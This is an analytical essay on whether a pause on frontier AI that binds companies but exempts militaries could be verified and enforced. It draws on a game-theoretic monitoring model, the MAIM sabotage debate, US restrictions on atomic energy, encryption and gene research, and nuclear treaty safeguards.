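Defence planners might not find this reassuring, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. On Gan's figures, that much monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

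Even the lower standard requires too much monitoring if the window is too short. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 × *m* to monitoring, where *m* is the number of findings per month, so neither will accept more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 6.9 months to meet the standard.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Can cooperation hold? |
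|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation could last only until month 10.9. Plan A's five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring or some other help, such as a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's example, that promise extends cooperation to month 25.5.

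The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and assumed that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though a leader in the example that waited out a full three-year pause would fall behind for a while but still reach the most advanced level first. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every variant Gan tries that has a window.

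Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk that inspections will expose military secrets, which is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the model, doubling the resources needed for monitoring is enough to prevent an agreement, so including that risk could easily change the answer for military sites.

### What a military exemption would do to the window

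Gan does not model a military exemption, so we have to infer the effect of one. An exempt laboratory breaks no rule by training a better model, so in Gan's terms the chance of a finding is zero and monitoring deters nothing. The window keeps shrinking as the laboratory adds chips, and the laboratory can also lawfully close the gap that Gan's model holds fixed.

Suppose American companies halt, the Pentagon does no frontier training, and an exempt Chinese laboratory is six months behind with a tenth of the research compute that the American leader would have used. Gan's formula for a rival that relies entirely on its own research implies that the laboratory would reach the halted American frontier in about 11 months. If it started a year into the pause, it would need less than seven months. Even if American intelligence saw this happening, the president would have to choose between accepting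 it and abandoning an agreement that China was keeping.

The Pentagon would more likely use its own exemption, in which case the two militaries would be racing while their companies stood still.

One advantage of an exemption is that a military team that never stopped work could respond to foreign cheating faster than a company that had sent its researchers home. In Gan's example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. But the same team would be just as useful for a breakout, and the rival would know that. Under a threshold pause, a large military training run would be a breach, so monitoring could deter it.

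### Restarting, sanctions and chip controls

The simplest answer to cheating is to resume research, which requires no action against the other country. Threatening to do so deters cheating only if resuming would be better than continuing to wait. In Gan's main example, resuming is better because it recovers 1.2 in strategic value against a loss of 0.8. An open race in that example has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

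Gan bases the model on a much grimmer scenario, in which the chance is 80 per cent. At that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart during the first six months of the pause, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation can hold from about month 6 to month 10. A government that fears the race enough to want a pause may therefore struggle to convince a cheat that it would start racing again.

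Sanctions don't have this problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. A pause agreement could set similar penalties for secret training. Iran enriched more uranium in response to American sanctions, but this is poor evidence of how a country caught cheating would react, because the United States had already left the nuclear deal. The bigger worry is that two years into Gan's pause, sanctions would have less than six months to change a government's mind, and a government expecting a decisive lead would have good reason to hold out.

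Chip export controls also delay a rival only slightly in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion, for instance by guarding research secrets better, lengthens it to 14.9. This comparison assumes that the follower mostly copies the leader.

Chip controls are a late punishment because a country already running a secret project has the chips it needs. The United States also already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. If it had loosened those controls as part of a deal, it could threaten to restore them, but it could not take back the chips already delivered.

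### Sabotage

A state could also attack the forbidden project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this even without a treaty. They expect each power to threaten to disable any rival project that might give its owner a decisive lead. Attacks would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

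Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at large fleets of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is dangerously late, and that AI is taking over research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. It prefers earlier limits on chip production or on concentrations of computing power.

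In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line lies.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue against MAIM, since China might not dare to hack an American AI project if the US could respond with nuclear weapons. Both points are plausible, and together they weaken MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat deters cyberattacks, it may deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

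It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI notes that developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without ending a project, because the threat of it forces a rival to spend money on protection instead of research.

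Delaying a rival is more useful under a pause than in a race. If a country that cheats needs 5.7 months to catch up, an attack that delays it by three months gives the other side about 50% more time to restart. But a military laboratory would probably be better protected than a company. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Firing a missile at a military laboratory would also be an attack on the other country's armed forces.

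A state might also attack by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see chips being bought for a Chinese cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is racing to build superintelligence. It notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, so they could also miss a real advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race to superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. Their answer is fair where there is no agreement. A pause could reduce the danger by giving both sides a measurable limit and inspections, but exempting military clusters would restore much of it.

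Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, and the results of those efforts are discouraging. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged most of them. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency had also never inspected another declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. A second war had begun in February, and Iran argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

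The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but afterward outsiders knew less about what remained. A copy of an AI model is much easier to hide than uranium, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make attacks less rewarding by hardening, hiding and dispersing their systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Hiding and dispersing data centres would make a pause far harder for inspectors to verify, though resilience may be good advice for countries that have no pause to enforce.

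## When governments restricted civilian research and kept their own programmes

The United States has several times restricted civilian work in a field while its own agencies continued theirs. It did this most thoroughly with atomic energy after 1946, and much less successfully with encryption from the 1970s to the 1990s. It has also cut off funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, with an exception for national security. These cases are probably the best evidence on whether a selective pause on AI could work domestically, though none matches it exactly.

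### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1954

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone else needed a licence to use atomic energy, and the Commission could not license an industrial use until 90 days after Congress received a report on it. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the law in practice allowed no private commercial use.

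The Act still allowed private research and told the Commission to support it. It banned private atomic weapons but not research on them. A physicist could work on bomb designs, but the Commission could not give applicants enough material to build a bomb. A limit on training compute would similarly ration the input and leave most ideas unrestricted.

The rules on information were much stricter. Almost any knowledge about making weapons or fissile material became secret the moment someone produced it, even in a private laboratory. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that a researcher without a security clearance could make a discovery and have no right to possess it. The bill's first draft left basic science open and controlled only technical know-how, but Congress found the two too hard to separate, and one witness said they "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

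The government seldom had to punish anyone. In 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine also destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their research on uranium centrifuges, and all four did. The government sued an uncooperative private party only once, in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a temporary ban but dropped the case after much the same information appeared elsewhere.

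The Act set some limits on the state's own programme. The Commission could produce bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and the armed forces could not make or acquire atomic weapons unless he directed it. The Act also defined "person" to include other federal agencies, which the published summary of the Sanders-Casar bill does not do. But every president consented. The stockpile grew every year, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

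| Year | US warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 |

While the 1946 Act kept companies out, the number of warheads rose 189-fold and their total yield nearly 1,900-fold. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, attributes this growth to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that better weapons would bring security, and an ever-expanding idea of what deterrence required. The ban on private work did not cause the growth, but it did not weaken any of those motives either. It may have helped the programme slightly, since the government had no commercial competitors for uranium or physicists.

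The public could not follow how fast the weapons programme was growing. The government had published the totals up to 1948, but it kept the later ones secret until 1993.

Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union either. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The most damaging leak therefore came from the government's own programme, not from the private researchers whom Congress later restricted. Secrecy had also given the Soviets a clue. After American scientists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, a Soviet physicist noticed the gap in the journals and concluded that the work had become secret.

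Congress relaxed the restrictions on companies in 1954, after eight years, because it feared falling behind other countries in civilian nuclear power. Walker and Wellock write that officials saw Britain and the Soviet Union making progress on civilian reactors and worried about American prestige. One commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". The same Cold War rivalry that had justified the restrictions became a reason to relax them. A selective pause on AI could end the same way if Chinese companies began to win foreign customers, even if nobody had solved the safety problems.

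The 1954 law also made the Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. According to Walker and Wellock, the Commission put weapons and promotion ahead of safety and gradually lost the public's trust. In the mid-1950s it approved construction of a fast breeder reactor in Michigan despite its own safety advisers' reservations. Any AI regulator that also ran the government's frontier models would face a similar conflict.

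### Encryption, 1970s to 1990s

The NSA could not restrict cryptography research by controlling a physical material such as uranium. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. They used no classified information, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

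The following year Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption might break arms-export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead, but Hellman presented his students' work because Stanford could more easily defend a professor in court.

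The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government formal power to order anyone who applied for a patent to keep the invention secret. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives traced the practice to wartime and said it still operated without "peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". In 1978 the Patent Office issued such orders to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, for an encryption device, and to three Seattle engineers for a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced two years in prison if he disclosed his invention. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government lifted the orders within months.

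NSA officials disagreed about the scrambler. According to an agency history quoted in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The agency's operations staff still wanted a secrecy order.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted the Pentagon to have more control over trade or universities. He settled for asking researchers to submit their papers to the agency before publication. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and found problems with two, which it resolved with the researchers.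 The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as uses for encryption multiplied.

Even a compulsory review might have missed the most important work. The NSA saw Ronald Rivest's application for a federal research grant and raised no objection, because he had described his plans so generally that it "did not spot the threat". Rivest and two colleagues went on to devise RSA, which became one of the main ways of securing internet traffic. An office that had to approve AI research in advance would face the same difficulty, since a useful new training method may look routine in an application.

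The NSA had more success influencing standards. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the government's standard cipher, which banks and companies used for two decades. IBM had planned 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, so they agreed on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key.

Export controls also worked for a time. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using spare computers. Many American companies preferred not to maintain two versions of a product, so the export rules weakened some of the software they sold at home.

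In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to provide strong encryption for telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a chip's key and could release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Its use was voluntary. Privacy groups and technology companies attacked the plan, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

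Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad, so anyone could get strong encryption. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and never charged him. US export rules also became hard to defend, because they let people export encryption code in a printed book but not the same code on a disk.

Lawsuits added to the pressure on the government to relax its controls. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. That September the full court agreed to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999) and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Three months later the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger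 v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but it sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new rules. Neither case produced a final ruling against the controls, although Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, writes that *Bernstein* struck them down.

Commerce probably mattered more, because banks and online shops needed strong encryption and foreign companies could supply it if American ones could not. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

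None of this restrained the NSA's own work. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial products easier for the agency to break. The controls were also not a complete failure from the agency's point of view. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign use of strong encryption spread more slowly than he had feared, mainly because there was little demand for it outside governments.

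The rules that the NSA is reportedly considering for AI-assisted cryptography, including a first look at significant discoveries, would revive much of Inman's system. They might work better if only a few companies have models capable of the research. But keeping a discovery secret does not prevent others from making it. British intelligence worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but academics had found them independently by 1977.

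### Genetic research

Biologists began one pause themselves in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but researchers apparently kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments.

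The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. That made agreement easier, but it meant the scientists asked nothing of armed forces. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own. It used the new techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work Berg's letter had asked everyone to postpone. The moratorium succeeded among the scientists who joined it but had no effect on the Soviet programme, which was the most dangerous in the field.

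In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread between mammals through the air. The government applied the pause to all federal agencies but only asked privately funded researchers to stop, which made it nearly the reverse of a pause that binds only companies. An agency could still fund a project if the agency's head judged the work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

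Laboratories complied with the pause when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told them to stop. But the NIH initially halted 21 projects and had exempted 10 of them by the time the pause ended in December 2017. Some of the exempted work, such as developing animals in which to test MERS treatments, may well have been justified. Still, each exemption came from the head of the agency that wanted to fund the research. The figures cover only the NIH, so they do not show whether defence agencies used the exception.

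President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with poor oversight, and to suspend federally funded research of this kind at home until the government had a new policy. Agencies could still make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office for review. This is better than letting each agency judge itself, though the reviewers also work for the president. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal money for biological research for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which the 2014 pause had left to voluntary restraint.

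### How AI compares

Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether the work needs a scarce physical input, how many people or organisations can do it, how easily others can copy the result, and how badly the state wants it.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Number of actors | Ease of copying | State demand | Did it hold among civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–54 | Fissile material | Few, mostly working for the government | Low for material, higher for designs | Very high | Yes |
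| Encryption, 1970s–90s | None | A few dozen researchers at first, later a whole industry | Very high | High | Only for a time |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Little | A small research community | High | Low in the US, high in the Soviet Union | Yes, for seven months |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Secure laboratories | Few | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, but NIH exempted nearly half its projects |
| AI in 2026 | Chips for large training runs | Few companies, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers | Very high for finished models | Very high | – |

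Training a frontier AI model resembles atomic energy in that it requires thousands of chips that few factories can make. A trained model is much more like encryption because it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so a thief could carry it out of the building on a single drive. Training methods are even easier to copy, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes them as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

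The failure of encryption controls is therefore strong evidence against trying to suppress published methods or recall open-weight models, but weaker evidence against banning large training runs. The NSA was trying to stop the spread of existing mathematics, whereas a ban on training would apply before there was a model to copy.

Having few actors to watch seems to help a government less than one might expect. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptography researchers in 1982, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood their work as well as anyone but still lost control of the field. Having only a few companies to watch would help an AI regulator mainly because those companies have chips that others can't easily get.

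Private firms obeyed the law and stayed out of atomic energy while the government's arsenal grew 189-fold, so a military exemption need not make a pause unenforceable at home. But Congress had an easier task in 1946 because the wartime bomb project had already put the laboratories, the plants and many of the best physicists under government control. The Act only had to keep others out. The AI equivalents are in private hands, so Congress would have to close down a whole industry to get to where it started in 1946.

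The four features leave out commercial demand, which may matter more than any of them. Companies gave up little by staying out of atomic energy. Walker and Wellock quote a business symposium where, as late as 1957, there was no prospect of quick profits in sight. Encryption controls were relaxed once a large industry needed encryption, and AI companies already have far more customers and money at stake than software firms did in the 1990s.

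Atomic energy is also a poor guide for people who fear that developers will lose control of AI. The 1946 Act aimed to keep bombs under government control, so a growing arsenal did not count as a failure. Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel because a virus can escape from a government laboratory as easily as from a private one. The government restricted its own funding for that research but let each agency decide when to make an exception.

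## What treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons show

Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons forbid weapons but protect the civilian work that could lead to them. A selective pause on AI would instead stop civilian research and let military work continue. This difference matters because most problems with the treaties have arisen over the line between forbidden and permitted work, and a selective pause would draw that line in a different place.

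| Agreement | What it forbids or limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons for all but five members | Civilian nuclear power, the five arsenals, fuel for naval reactors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | Civilian biology and research on defences |
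| START (1991) and New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons above set numbers | Weapons within the limits, and short-range ones |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemical weapons | The chemical industry, and small amounts for research on protection |
| Companies-only AI pause | Private frontier research | All state programmes |

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

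The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and the historian Jonathan Hunt calls them "legacy members" in *The Nuclear Club*. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty does not require the five to admit inspectors.

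In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

States that could have built a bomb gave up the most by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some hesitated. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that Australian atomic officials thought they could build a bomb "on short notice", and that their prime minister did not want to give up that option for 25 years. West Germany stayed undecided for months after the negotiations ended, despite special American assurances. Both eventually joined, and they could rely on their alliances with the United States instead of a bomb.

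President Lyndon Johnson tried to soften the inequality in 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". His offer answered the complaint that inspections would handicap the civilian industries of countries without weapons, but the Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that politics and economics compromised the idea in practice. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but these cover only "selected facilities" and let the states withdraw material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

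Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the bargain was not enough by itself. The superpowers also worked together to coerce some of the states that would not join or comply, and this was feasible because most states complied willingly. Even so, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. These four additional nuclear powers are still far fewer than the 15 to 25 countries that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have the bomb by the 1970s.

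The five have not kept their side of the bargain well. The world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It had fallen to 12,241 by January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), but some countries are now expanding their arsenals. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet, had warned beforehand that after another failure "We may lose the credibility of the NPT itself", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Viet named a dispute over Iran as a very important reason for the failure, so the treaty's unequal duties were not solely to blame. The treaty, though openly unequal, has remained in force for more than half a century.

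The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because the countries that gave up weapons got something in return, including civilian technology. A selective AI pause would take the civilian benefits away, so if Washington and Beijing halted AI companies everywhere but kept their own military programmes, they would have to offer other countries different compensation, such as cheap access to existing models or protection against AI-driven cyberattacks.

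The reversal also changes what inspectors look for. Under the NPT, they track uranium and plutonium through civilian plants to check that none is diverted to a weapons programme, which would violate the treaty. Under a pause that applied only to companies, a company could lawfully move its researchers and chips into a military programme.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives inspectors the aim of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly inspectors should detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

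The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The last column gives the agency's traditional detection goals, the longest time it aims to allow between a diversion and its discovery.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
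| Either material in other unused forms, such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that diverted plutonium metal could in principle finish the parts for a bomb about three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the diversion. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money, so its figures haven't changed since 1980. Fixed figures are tolerable for plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but a limit on training compute would soon need revising because training methods keep improving.

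Large plants are also difficult to monitor because a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Very large data centres present the same problem, since even a small percentage of unexplained chip-hours is a lot of computing.

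The IAEA can account for nuclear material more easily where it comes in separate, identifiable pieces that inspectors can count, as at most reactors, than where they have to measure it, as with liquid in a pipe. An AI chip is like a fuel assembly, since it has a serial number and inspectors can check that it is still there. The work the chip does is more like the liquid. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a better model for a register of chips than for a limit on training.

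### The clause for naval fuel

The closest parallel in these treaties to a military exemption from an AI pause is paragraph 14 of the NPT's standard safeguards agreement. It lets a state without nuclear weapons remove nuclear material from safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity". The paragraph exists because the NPT bans nuclear weapons but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors.

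The state must first tell the IAEA about the military activity and promise not to use the material for weapons while safeguards are suspended. The two then agree on the period or circumstances of the suspension. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume once it returns to peaceful use. But the agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and it "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

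More than 50 years later, no country has concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are all in talks. Australia's case is the most contentious because the United States and Britain plan to supply it with submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium, under the 2021 AUKUS pact. The amount is 4 tonnes, enough for 160 bombs, according to an objection that the IAEA circulated to its members. Brazil and South Korea plan to use low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich much further to make a weapon.

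Australia would receive sealed reactors with enough fuel for their whole working lives, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. He calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects that inspectors will be unable to check thousands of kilograms of uranium in the three programmes.

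Britain replied for the AUKUS countries in September 2026 that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval reactors, and that the arrangement would let the IAEA keep meeting its technical objectives (FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*). In November China also objected to South Korea's talks. It wants all the agency's member states to decide how to monitor the fuel, while the United States says the IAEA can negotiate this itself (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). China has its own reason to object, since it would have to face these submarines in a war, but rivals are the countries that a military exemption has to satisfy.

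Paragraph 14 is nonetheless stricter than the exemption in a companies-only pause. Under a similar rule, a defence ministry would have to declare how many chips it was removing from inspection, promise not to train a forbidden model on them, and return them to the register afterwards. Inspectors could then reconcile their chip counts, but they would still have to trust the promise, because a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not. By contrast, a navy that wanted to make a bomb from submarine fuel would have to cut open a sealed reactor, and the fuel would be missing afterwards.

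### Iraq's hidden programme

Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a weapon from its inspected reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors uncovered the main programme in the summer of 1991 with help from a defector. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when the inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

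The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little power to check whether they were complete. In 1993 it began work on stronger rules, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. An IAEA booklet describes the aim as credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities".

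The protocol also covers research on steps such as enrichment, but its definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". A similar exception for AI could leave out a lot of research, since many advances start with small experiments.

More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it. It also came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow more than 15,000-fold over six years, so an AI treaty would need to deal with undeclared sites before its first big failure.

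### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each said they would stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They signed no agreement and carried out no inspections, but the pause held from early November 1958 until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning.

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
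|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 159 nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958, and 244 in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet tests included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. Soviet engineers must have spent months preparing their series while the testing moratorium was still in place. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet Union resuming tests, but did not begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

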